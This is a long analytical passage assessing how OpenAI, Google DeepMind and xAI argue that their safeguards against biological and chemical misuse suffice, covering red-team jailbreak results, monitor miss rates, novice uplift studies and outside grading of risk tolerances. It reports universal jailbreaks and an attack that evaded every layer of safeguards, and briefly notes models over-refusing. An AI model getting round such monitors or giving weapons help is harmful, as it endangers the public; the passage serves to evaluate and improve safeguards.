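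OpenAI discusses residual risk only qualitatively. It first claims that, with the safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm" through the pathways it describes. It later acknowledges that someone may discover a new universal jailbreak after release, but considers this risk sufficiently minimized because such jailbreaks will be hard to find, people who seek dangerous content may lose their accounts, and the company expects to learn of public jailbreaks and fix them.

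OpenAI names four further risks and gives a reason for accepting each:

- Experts disagree about where to draw the line on research with both peaceful and harmful uses, so some dangerous content may leak. OpenAI says its policy errs towards refusing too much.
- Users may combine harmless-looking answers from several sessions. OpenAI calls this risk low, citing its study of novices.
- Forbidden information may appear briefly in the visible record of the agent's work before the final answer is blocked. OpenAI doubts that it would be detailed enough to cause harm.
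- A planned programme will give vetted researchers a less restricted model, so safety will partly depend on their security. OpenAI considers the risk minimal because of its vetting.

These are reasonable concerns, and listing them suggests that OpenAI was not trying to hide its weak points. But readers can't tell whether "low" and "minimal" refer to similar probabilities, which of the five risks is the largest, or how large the total risk is. The list is also hard to reconcile with the claim that users "cannot" cause severe harm. A more defensible claim would be that most attackers will fail and that OpenAI will catch the rest in time.

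That version depends on how quickly OpenAI catches people. OpenAI tested this by sending two days of red-teaming traffic through its enforcement process. The process queued every active red-teamer for human review, and staff then banned their accounts. This is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't report how long the bans took or whether anyone tried to return under another name.

### Novices, experts and the people in between

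OpenAI says it developed profiles of possible attackers with differing motivations, resources and capabilities, but it does not publish them. Its public summary describes two pathways. In the first, which corresponds to the High threshold, the model helps novices acquire or create a known biological threat and use it. In the second, it helps experts create, modify and use one. The threshold did not require OpenAI to address the second pathway, but outside specialists found it concerning, and OpenAI says it put mitigations in place before launch.

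OpenAI also worked with these specialists to map how someone might obtain or modify a known respiratory virus, and catalogued dozens of techniques. It gave priority to "critical" steps, which are those that several types of attacker have to take, where failure seriously delays attackers or makes them give up, and where AI can play a central part. This is a sound way to decide where safeguards matter most, because blocking one indispensable step can stop the whole plan.

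The framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the system card says that OpenAI considered nation states, terrorist organisations and lone attackers. OpenAI expects a successful attacker to need the model for weeks or months. But the public text doesn't say how many hours a day the attacker would work, how much money they have, how many accounts they control or how skilled they are at jailbreaking. It also doesn't define an expert or say whether the safeguards are supposed to withstand a nation state.

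OpenAI's capability tests suggest that two pathways may be too few. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience and judgement. Such people are better prepared than the novices in the first pathway, but they may know little about the pathogen. The experts also warned about a persistent "resourceful novice". The model still made errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's time and thousands of dollars, so the size of an attacker's budget matters.

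The assumption that attackers need weeks or months matters even more, because OpenAI relies on that time to notice them. It seems more plausible for a novice who has to learn every step than for an expert who is stuck on one. Two virologists from SecureBio, who tested the agent for about ten hours, found that they could combine background knowledge, experimental design, protocols and practical help in one complex request more effectively than with earlier models. An attacker might still need months in the laboratory, but if they needed fewer conversations with the agent, OpenAI would have fewer chances to intervene.

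### How the safeguards performed

OpenAI tested the model's training on two sets of difficult prompts. The first came from red-teamers with relevant doctorates who were trying to extract forbidden information, and the model answered 87.9% of their prompts safely. The second was a filtered sample resembling the riskiest requests from real users, and the model answered 96.9% of these safely. An older model, o4-mini, scored 77.9% and 90.5%.

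The reasoning monitor had a recall of 83.8%, so it missed about one in six of the answers it should have caught. OpenAI deliberately made the test hard, using only borderline cases and jailbreaks that had gotten past an earlier version. About a third of the answers the monitor flagged were acceptable, because OpenAI chose to catch more dangerous answers even if that meant more false alarms.

OpenAI doesn't combine these figures into a failure rate for the whole system. Suppose that the layers failed independently and that all the published rates applied to the red-teamers' prompts. The share of prompts that produced a harmful answer and got it past both classifiers would be:

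0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 2.4%

At that rate, someone who needed a single answer would get it within 20 tries about 38% of the time, if OpenAI didn't ban them first. The true figure could be much higher, because a prompt subtle enough to fool the model may also fool the monitor, or much lower, because the monitor would probably do better on easier cases. The calculation still shows that OpenAI's argument relies heavily on attackers needing many answers and on OpenAI's ability to ban them.

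In a separate exercise, 16 experienced red-teamers with relevant doctorates tried to score as highly as possible on grading schemes for dangerous biological information. They considered 110 of their 179 submissions unsafe and the other 69 safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the model had refused too much. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. Before release, the company either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed.

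Sixteen out of 179 is about 9%, but this is not the attack success rate, because participants chose what to submit and OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts they made or how long they worked. OpenAI also doesn't publish the thresholds, so readers can't tell how dangerous an answer had to be to exceed them. It doesn't say how many of the 16 cases it fixed or how many it decided to allow.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, spent 40 hours over two weeks attacking the system. It found three partial vulnerabilities, which let attacks past some layers of defence but not all. It warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. It also found the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested comparably. Forty hours is one working week for one person, but OpenAI's threat model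 includes attackers who persist for weeks or months.

The UK AI Security Institute had more success, finding seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and repair that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI had given the testers its policy text and the monitor's reasoning, which made weaknesses easier for them to find than for an ordinary attacker. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities behind all seven attacks and planned to give the institute the updated system for further tests. The published account doesn't include results from those tests, so it shows that OpenAI could fix known vulnerabilities but not how hard it would be to find new ones.

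### The novice study

OpenAI also tested whether the finished product helped people without biological training. After a trial run with experienced red-teamers, a contractor recruited people with STEM backgrounds outside biology. They had at least a day to get used to ChatGPT Agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes, one with ordinary search tools and one with those tools plus the agent. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about producing and using either abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax.

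| Quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) | +5.8 points |
| Anthrax | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) | −0.9 points |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as a Cohen's d of 0.6, or a difference of 0.6 standard deviations between the average scores with and without the agent. By the usual convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. OpenAI then tested whether the effect was larger than 0.6 and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax, far from statistical significance.

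A non-significant result is weak evidence by itself, but these p-values are so high that the opposite test, of whether the effect was below 0.6, would give p-values of about 0.05 for abrin and 0.01 for anthrax. The data therefore count against a large effect but are less informative about a moderate one. The published margins of error imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to +15 points for the difference on the abrin quiz.

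The study's design limits its conclusion more than the statistics do. Participants had an hour, whereas the attackers OpenAI assumes have weeks or months. Every participant who used the agent had the version with safeguards, so the study can't separate the effect of the safeguards from the limits of the model. Anthropic's smaller trial was more informative on this point because it included one group with an unguarded model and another with a working jailbreak. OpenAI gave its novices no jailbreak, although a real novice attacker might find one online. Neither quiz covered a respiratory virus, the kind of pathogen for which OpenAI had mapped the steps to a weapon.

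OpenAI fairly describes the study as "some additional reassurance", but elsewhere says it "demonstrated" a low risk that users could assemble dangerous knowledge by asking for more and more detail or by combining harmless answers from different sessions. A one-hour quiz hardly tests that risk, because someone using these methods would spread their questions over days or weeks.

### What the GPT-5 report added

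OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (7 August 2025) refers readers to the ChatGPT Agent card for the threat model and repeats its two pathways. OpenAI treated the reasoning version as High mainly to prepare for more capable updates. The model alone gave safe answers to 92.1% of the red-teamers' prompts, a higher share than the agent's, and to 95.7% of the prompts resembling real traffic, slightly lower than the agent's. OpenAI reused the same classifiers without testing them again.

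GPT-5 was also OpenAI's first High model in biology to be available through its API, which lets developers build the model into their own products. A dangerous request could therefore come from a developer or from one of the developer's customers, and OpenAI acknowledges that telling them apart can be hard. It introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each customer, so that OpenAI can block an individual without cutting off the whole product. The identifier was optional at first, but if OpenAI sees repeated harmful requests, it will recommend that the developer use it and may withdraw access from those who decline.

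The most useful addition was information about the effort needed to find jailbreaks. OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biological fields to look for jailbreaks in the API over ten days. They could discuss their work and build on each other's findings. In about 380 hours they reported 46 possible jailbreaks, or one every 8.2 hours. OpenAI considered the information in only three of these reports specific enough to be useful in practice for bioweapons development, or roughly one every 127 hours. OpenAI says its monitor would have blocked all three.

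A much larger group attacked GPT-5 through Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests. They made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, a success rate of 0.98%. OpenAI sorted the reports into six types and checked ten examples of each. Its monitor would have stopped 58 of the 60, and OpenAI judged the other two to be grading mistakes. This is good evidence that the monitor adds protection. But even if the 58 jailbreaks were a random sample, catching them all would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%. An attacker would also try to develop jailbreaks that the monitor misses.

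FAR.AI doubled its testing time to 80 hours and found one possible attack that got past the monitoring system, but the attack greatly reduced the quality of the answers. It found no jailbreak that defeated every layer and still produced high-quality output. OpenAI was fixing some of the weaknesses and said that it listed any it had not addressed in its "residual risk section". The public card's list of remaining risks covers policy grey areas, piecemeal questioning, trusted access and the API, but does not identify any specific weakness that FAR.AI found.

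The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, also evaluated the model and its safeguards. The British testers again had inside information about the monitor. They found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals without making it less capable, and one evaded every layer of safeguards. OpenAI wrote that this jailbreak "is being patched", which suggests the repair was unfinished when it published the card. The company argued that a real attacker would have triggered many flags while developing the method and eventually lost access.

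That may be right, and an attacker without the institute's inside information would probably need longer. But this was a known failure of the whole system, so a stated risk tolerance would have been particularly useful. OpenAI could have said whether one unpatched universal jailbreak was acceptable at release and, if so, for how long. Instead, it repeated its conclusion that the risk was sufficiently minimized. It also repeated the claim that novices gained no significant uplift, without describing a new study on GPT-5.

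### Criticism and praise

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the AI Lab Watch blog, identified the central problem before either product came out. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he called the suggested safeguards against misuse "fine directions" but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". He pointed out that a promise to sufficiently minimize risk would be both necessary and sufficient at any level of dangerous capability. Because the same promise fits a slightly dangerous model and an extremely dangerous one, it doesn't specify how much more evidence the second needs.

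He found a similar gap in the High threshold for biology, which could mean that 0.01% of novices become able to create a threat or that all of them do. He also questioned the use of past jailbreak rates as evidence. If even one team's success would be unacceptable, a low average rate is weak evidence that a sophisticated team couldn't repeatedly jailbreak the new model. The rate is more informative if the company is worried about a hundred teams and can accept a few successes. OpenAI therefore can't choose the right test until it decides how much misuse it will tolerate.

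Stein-Perlman did think the new framework was better organised than the old one. OpenAI had previously planned to judge its safeguards by running ordinary capability tests on the protected model, but a model could refuse direct questions and still be easy to jailbreak. He also considered biological misuse relatively low-stakes for models that a company can withdraw, because small-scale misuse would probably be noticed before anything larger happened. This is less reassuring under OpenAI's own criteria, because the framework covers only harms that are felt immediately or can't be stopped once they begin, and the first successful release of a contagious pathogen could be such a harm.

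The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, assessed the ChatGPT Agent safeguards much more favorably. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran praised OpenAI for taking precautions without definitive evidence of danger, publishing a detailed system card and inviting extensive outside testing. She compared its policy to a traffic light because it blocks help with weapons, gives only general answers to questions with both peaceful and harmful uses, and allows basic science. She recommended the approach as a model for other developers.

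Teran mainly judged OpenAI's process against the rest of the industry, and by that standard the praise is deserved. The company consulted specialists, gave government testers unusual access and reported several of their successful attacks. Stein-Perlman asked what evidence would be enough, which a good process does not establish. Teran left some of the same questions open, including how well the system would resist jailbreaking and how quickly OpenAI could detect and stop malicious users. She said the real test would be performance over the following months.

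### OpenAI's practice in 2026

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2 in December, describes the safeguards as "largely the same" as those for earlier GPT-5 models. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the highest cybersecurity level in the company's framework, Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had paused the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The announcement lists the new controls but does not state how much risk they had to remove.

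OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is more explicit about one attacker assumption, the number of attempts. OpenAI ran automated attackers that could study the model's answers and change strategy over several turns, and reported results for different numbers of attempts. With *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. For persistent attackers, this is a much better measure than an average refusal rate. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers it uses in the released product, so the results describe one layer of the defence.

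In that card's safety overview, OpenAI calls Astra "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview gives neither an accepted level of biological risk nor an estimate of the remaining risk. The budget test could provide a tolerance if OpenAI stated in advance the pass rate it required at a given number of attempts.

The newest flagship models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, followed on 17 November. OpenAI rates both High for biology and chemistry, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions with different safeguards. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all such requests. The versions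 with full production safeguards had always refused them, so testing only those versions would have missed the weakness.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on biological and chemical threat modelling, so the company's argument still includes an account of possible attackers. That section is the natural place to look for the attacker's budget, jailbreaking skill and number of accounts, which OpenAI left out in 2025.

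## Google DeepMind's and xAI's shorter statements

In 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI argued for their safeguards in a few pages of their model cards rather than in separate safeguard reports. To work out what each company was claiming, readers have to combine those pages with its safety framework.

### The Deep Think model card

About one page of the 20-page card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think describes the safeguards against CBRN misuse. Google DeepMind says its mitigations "address the risks we have identified" and cites an internal safety case. "Address" could mean anything from a modest reduction to near-elimination. Readers also can't tell which risks the company identified, because it keeps its threat models secret.

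Google DeepMind says it blocks dangerous answers, limits how much people can use the model in a given time, and automatically flags suspicious conversations for human experts to review, after which it may disable the account. Red-teamers tried both universal jailbreaks and ones tailored to a single question, but the company doesn't say how many people took part, how long they worked or how often they succeeded. The model card does report scores for ordinary content safety and for the tone of the model's refusals, so it could have included these figures too.

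The company relies on catching attackers partway through a long project. It reviews conversations after they happen, with a system it describes as slower but more powerful than real-time checks. An attacker who needs several weeks will probably lose the account if a review takes a day, but may already have finished if it takes a month.

The AI Lab Watch post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* criticises the card for giving "almost no information about its safeguards", and notes that Google DeepMind didn't even say that it uses classifiers to block bad answers. The criticism is fair, though it doesn't show that the safeguards were weak. Evidence about them may have been in the safety case, which the company's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch.

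Google DeepMind also collected some of the figures needed to estimate risk. It asked its expert red-teamers, eight internal and seven external, how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model and how much time the attacker would save. It reports only that they estimated "substantial uplift" in some stages compared with web searches, and that they disagreed about the chance of success without the model. The company could have published the range of their estimates without revealing anything about how to make a weapon.

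### An "appropriate level" of risk

The second version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which was current when Deep Think came out, requires a safety case for a model that reaches a capability threshold. The safety case must show that severe risks "have been minimised to an appropriate level". The framework gives no figure for that level and doesn't describe a result that would exceed it. Google DeepMind (2025) called the level "acceptable" when it announced the framework in February, and in September Google DeepMind (2025) wrote of reducing risks to "manageable levels". METR noted in its survey of frameworks that there was no consensus on how to determine an acceptable level of risk.

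A corporate governance body at Google DeepMind decides whether the safety case is adequate, so the risk tolerance is whatever that body accepts, much as OpenAI's is whatever its chief executive accepts. The short model card broke no commitment, because Google DeepMind did not promise to publish its safety cases. It said only that it aimed to inform government authorities if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

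The framework is clearer about theft. For models at the CBRN threshold, it recommends the second of the security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, on the grounds that low-resourced actors are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. But attackers may not need to steal the weights themselves, because a capable criminal group could steal them and then sell or publish them. AI Lab Watch found it credible that the company met this level but considered the level too low.

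### Google DeepMind's position after Deep Think

In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) again argued from the models' capabilities. The company said further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think had not reached the CBRN threshold, and that Gemini 3 Pro had not either. It kept safeguards in place as a precaution.

By then the threshold had changed from one concerning low-resourced actors and mass casualties to one covering uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Under the new framework, Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach the alert threshold that comes before the main one, which Deep Think had reached under the old framework. Yet Gemini 3 Pro scored notably higher than Deep Think on questions about DNA cloning and about the same on the Virology Capabilities Test.

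Google DeepMind based this conclusion partly on its red-teamers' finding that the model mostly saved time by summarising public information. It also considered preliminary results from a trial in which novices did physical laboratory work with help from language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a trial provides more relevant evidence than a quiz score. The company argues that its new framework reflects real-world harm better than one focused on capability alone. But because the definition and the evidence changed together, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the reassurance came from each.

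Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do, so the new threshold requires at least a rough judgement about both. Google DeepMind says it attempts such estimates to decide which scenarios matter most, although it calls them "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. Anthropic had cited the same lack of data as its reason for having no numerical target. Google DeepMind's practice suggests that rough estimates can still be useful, but the company did not state how much expected harm counts as severe.

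Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. It requires a residual risk assessment for models that reach a threshold, and adds a lower CBRN threshold for attacks that would do "significant but not severe harm". The company will release a model if the resulting increase in the likelihood of harm "has been reduced to an acceptable level". This is closer to a risk tolerance than the 2025 wording because it specifies which quantity must be small, but it still doesn't specify what level is acceptable.

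The new version also makes the tolerance partly relative to competitors' models. Google DeepMind reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. That may be true of each release on its own, but if every developer reasons this way, each can point to the others while the total risk grows. The company acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective and says it aims to balance safety with innovation.

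Google DeepMind also raised its recommended security to a new "Security Level 2+", designed to defend against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. This partly meets AI Lab Watch's objection. A 2026 commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the higher standard and the additional threshold but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

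The company's public reports have since become much longer. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, the CBRN assessment alone takes up about ten pages, with separate parts on threat modelling, outside testing and whether the model deliberately underperformed in tests. An earlier chapter covers safeguards and monitoring.

### xAI's answer rates

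xAI made more specific claims than Google DeepMind. It concluded that, with its mitigations, Grok 4 "overall presents a low risk for malicious use and loss of control". It did not define "low", and the nearest it came to describing the residual risk was to say that its mitigations could "curtail a majority of the risk". That would be true even if 49% of the risk remained.

The main evidence was a test of how often Grok 4 answered requests it should have refused. xAI wrote requests showing clear intent to commit various crimes and translated them into several languages, producing thousands of queries. A second model judged whether Grok had refused. xAI then repeated the test with jailbreaks added either to the user's message or to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation.

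Grok 4 answered 0% of the requests without a jailbreak and at most 1% with one. These figures are rounded, so 0% means less than 0.5%, or up to 14 answers in a set of 3,000 queries. The model did worse on AgentHarm, a public test of harmful tasks that require a series of actions, carrying out 14% of them without a jailbreak. xAI continued to report similar tests in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026).

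| Model | No jailbreak | Jailbreak in user's message | Jailbreak in system prompt | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, API | 0% | 0% | 1% | 14% |
| Grok 4, web | 0% | 1% | not tested | not reported |
| Grok 4.1, thinking | 7% | 2% | 2% | 14% |
| Grok 4.1, non-thinking | 5% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Grok 4.20, single-agent | 0% | 1% | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent | 0% | 2% | 0% | not reported |

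Oddly, Grok 4.1 answered fewer requests with a jailbreak than without one. A likely explanation is that the jailbreaks were familiar enough to trigger refusals. xAI had found that a warning about jailbreaks in the system prompt protected Grok 4 well against "common" ones. Attackers will drop the jailbreak if plain requests work better, and persistent attackers will look for an uncommon one. The test used a fixed set of single messages, so it couldn't measure how well Grok resists an attacker who adapts.

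The requests were also unusually easy to recognise because they all made the harmful intent clear. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), another AI Lab Watch post, reports that about a week after xAI published the card, Grok 4 still complied with a direct request for procedures to make sarin. The request stated no intention to hurt anyone, which might explain why the model answered it despite scoring 0% on xAI's test. But xAI also said it had filters for chemical weapons, which should have caught the request whatever its stated purpose. The card contains no test of the filters. Grok was refusing the request by the time the post appeared, and xAI later published the instructions it had added to the system prompt.

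### Why one answer in 20 is not a risk tolerance

xAI did set a numerical limit. In its Risk Management Framework, published on the same day as the model card, xAI (2025) says its "risk acceptance criteria" for releasing a system is an answer rate of less than 1 in 20 on restricted queries. These come from an internal set of biology and chemistry questions that xAI developed with SecureBio, so the limit applies to a different test from the one in the model card. The framework doesn't specify whether the limit applies with jailbreaks, and the card doesn't report a result on that set.

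An answer rate is the share of forbidden questions on a test list that the model answers. It describes the model's behaviour on that list, and estimating a level of harm from it takes several more steps.

The list of test questions has to resemble what attackers would ask. Suppose a model answers 60 of 500 disguised questions, or 12%, and so fails xAI's test. If the tester adds 1,000 blunt questions that the model always refuses, the rate falls to 60 of 1,500, or 4%, and the same model passes.

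The average can also hide a weakness at a single critical step. xAI names five such steps on the way to a biological or chemical weapon, including planning, acquiring materials and laboratory methods. Suppose a test has 200 questions on each step, and the model answers 40 of the 1,000. It passes at 4%, but if all 40 answers concern the same step, it answers 20% of the questions on that step. An attacker stuck there gets much more help than the average suggests.

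The rate also measures single attempts, but a persistent attacker can try repeatedly or, as the AI Lab Watch post points out, find one universal jailbreak and reuse it.

Even a perfect measure of how many attackers get answers would not show how much the answers help. Suppose that 100 people a year seriously try to make a biological weapon and that ten of them get useful answers from a model. If those answers raise each person's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, the model causes an expected 0.01 extra successful attacks a year, or one a century. If a more capable model leaks just as often but raises each person's chance by two percentage points, it causes an expected 0.2 a year, or one every five years. A tolerance of one extra attack in 50 years would allow the first model and rule out the second. A limit of one answer in 20 gives the same result for both, so the harm it permits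 grows as models become more capable.

xAI does define the harm it is most concerned about: more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It focuses on requests that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of such an event. This sets a size of harm, and a much smaller one than OpenAI's thousands of deaths, but leaves the acceptable probability open. Its attacker assumptions are thinner. xAI published its five critical steps, which is more than Google DeepMind disclosed, but it describes the people taking them only as "bad" or "malicious" actors, without specifying their skill, budget or persistence.

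An answer-rate limit is still useful as a minimum standard if the company reports its result and keeps to the limit. xAI's record on a similar limit is discouraging. Its framework addressed the risk of losing control of a model by requiring a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a public test. A week later, as the AI Lab Watch post points out, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a rate of 71.9%. xAI explained that the model was less capable than Grok 4 and meant for coding, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". That may be reasonable, but the criterion had no exception for coding models. The framework does say elsewhere that the benefits of a release may outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies.

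### The claim about theft

xAI also says its security is good enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing its most important model information. Taken literally, this covers everyone from a lone hacker to a large criminal organisation, and is a stronger claim than Google DeepMind made. The framework offers no test results or outside audit to support it.

The AI Lab Watch post calls the claim implausible and cites two incidents. On the day xAI made it, news broke that the company had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations. The following week, Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, said that an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository. The exposed conversations are weak evidence of how well xAI guarded its weights. The alleged code theft is more relevant because an outsider can bribe or hack an employee, though a company may protect its weights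 better than its code. The post suggests that xAI could support the claim without releasing sensitive details by letting an auditor inspect its security and comment publicly.

xAI's framework gives a general reason for withholding information: the company may redact what it publishes to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property. It says it may give unredacted versions to vetted red-teamers and government agencies. This could justify leaving out details of its defences, but a summary of an auditor's findings would reveal much less.

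### xAI in 2026

xAI replaced the August framework with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which xAI (2025) dated 31 December and which keeps much of the earlier wording on malicious use. A further version from xAI (2026), dated 30 June, gives particular attention to malicious use and to jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards.

xAI's Grok 4.1 model card gives a miss rate for the input filter on restricted biology, a kind of figure missing from the Grok 4 card. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI says the filter refuses "almost all direct requests" about restricted chemical and biological knowledge, a statement that doesn't cover indirect ones. The card also lists real-time safety monitoring among further mitigations to explore.

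xAI has become more open about corrections. According to AI Lab Watch, the original Grok 4 card credited the UK AI Security Institute with testing the model's hacking abilities, and xAI removed the institute's name within two days without announcing the change or updating the card's date. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, has a dated list of changes that includes corrected test results.

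For Grok 4.6, xAI also cites an outside test of disguised requests, which its 2025 answer rates did not cover. LatchBio, which tests models on biological tasks, measured how well models refused hazardous work presented as legitimate research while still completing routine work. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 was the strongest model tested and the only one to score above 50% on both measures. This is better evidence than results on openly harmful requests. It also suggests that disguised requests remain difficult for models, since one could score above 50% and still help with nearly half of the hazardous tasks.

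## How outside groups scored the companies' risk tolerances

A company should set its risk tolerance before it judges a particular model, so its safety framework is the natural place to state it. Several outside groups have looked for risk tolerances in these frameworks and found very little. The most detailed grading comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies, and none reached 25% for setting a risk tolerance.

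### How a framework earned its percentage

All twelve companies had published a framework, as they promised to do at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The graders read only the frameworks, not system cards, research papers or safeguard reports. They graded the Anthropic policy in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, because the February 2026 replacement appeared after they had finished.

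They applied 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria have four parts, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, where 10% means its framework barely addresses the point and 50% means the framework covers it moderately well but with important gaps. One researcher scored the first three parts, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. The score for each part and the overall score are weighted averages.

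Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 16%. The median across the twelve companies was 18%. Risk tolerances belong to the second part, risk analysis and evaluation, where the median was 17%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would still score only 28% in that part.

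The paper's main tables give the highest score as 28% and rank OpenAI first, while its text and appendix give 30% and rank Meta first, so small differences between the companies' scores mean little.

### What the graders counted as a tolerance

SaferAI's ideal risk tolerance combines a probability, a severity and a period of time. The paper's example is less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. A company may also describe a harmful scenario in words and put a limit on its probability. OpenAI's "thousands of deaths" falls short of this standard because it gives a severity without a probability.

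Three tests of equal weight make up 80% of the score for setting a tolerance. The first is whether the company states a tolerance at least in words, the second is whether it gives scenarios with probabilities, and the third is whether it gives numbers for both severity and probability. The remaining 20% depends on whether the company consulted the public or regulators when choosing its tolerance, and whether it justified accepting more risk than other industries do.

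| Company | Tolerance in words | Scenarios with probabilities | Fully numerical | Score for setting a tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% | 16% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Hypothetical company with a perfect tolerance in words only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 27% |

The last row follows from the weights: 0.8 × (100 + 0 + 0) / 3 is about 27%. A score below 25% therefore sounds worse than it is, because a company that refused to use probabilities could score little higher, however clear its wording. Even a promise without numbers that outsiders could easily check would earn few marks under this heading.

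In another respect, the scoring was generous, because it gave companies credit for describing a harm without stating how much risk of it they would accept. Meta earned its 75% by listing "catastrophic outcomes" that it must strive to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. OpenAI and xAI got half marks for stating how many deaths or how much damage would count as severe. A stricter grader could have given all three companies zero without changing the overall finding.

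The scoring was also slightly uneven. OpenAI got 10% on the second test for quantifying severe harm without giving a probability. xAI had done much the same, using 100 deaths or $1 billion as its figures for severe harm, but got 0%, possibly because it had set no tolerance for losing control of a model.

Requiring a risk tolerance to be a product of severity and probability can treat very different risks as equal. A 1% chance of $500 million in damage and a 0.001% chance of $500 billion both come to an expected $5 million, but many people would worry far more about the second. The paper's own example avoids this problem by limiting the chance of exceeding a given loss. A company would probably need several such limits for pandemics, because the worst cases are so much worse than the typical ones.

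A tolerance also has to affect decisions. Stelling and colleagues want each company to pair a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score, with a measurable standard for its safeguards, and to show that meeting the standard keeps the remaining risk below the tolerance. They found that no company had shown this, and that none had set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. xAI's limit of answering one in 20 restricted questions looks like an exception, although it is a poor guide to harm.

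The frameworks did little better on threat models. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or the steps an attacker would take, and the paper calls xAI's five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon the best example in the industry. No company published a probability or severity for any scenario, so readers can't tell which attackers a company worries about most.

### A critique without scores

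In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reached a similar conclusion by argument. They reviewed five frameworks and found that none stated how much residual risk the company considered acceptable or included any provision for estimating probabilities. They wrote for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligent AI, but the views are their own.

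They want a process that produces the numbers, but they don't insist that the numbers appear in the framework, since the estimates should change as understanding improves. The process should cover the chance that a company fails to foresee a dangerous ability, the chance that it fails to detect one, the chance that it can't provide adequate protection, and the remaining risk.

This leads to their most useful distinction, between identifying risks and estimating the total risk. A company can list threats and deal with each one without knowing how much risk comes from threats it missed. Anthropic's policy, for example, left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that a lack of understanding doesn't justify leaving it out, but that a well-supported claim that the risk was below some percentage would. The same reasoning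 applies to Anthropic's safeguards report, in which the company judged six of seven routes to misuse unlikely without adding up the risks or allowing for a route it had missed.

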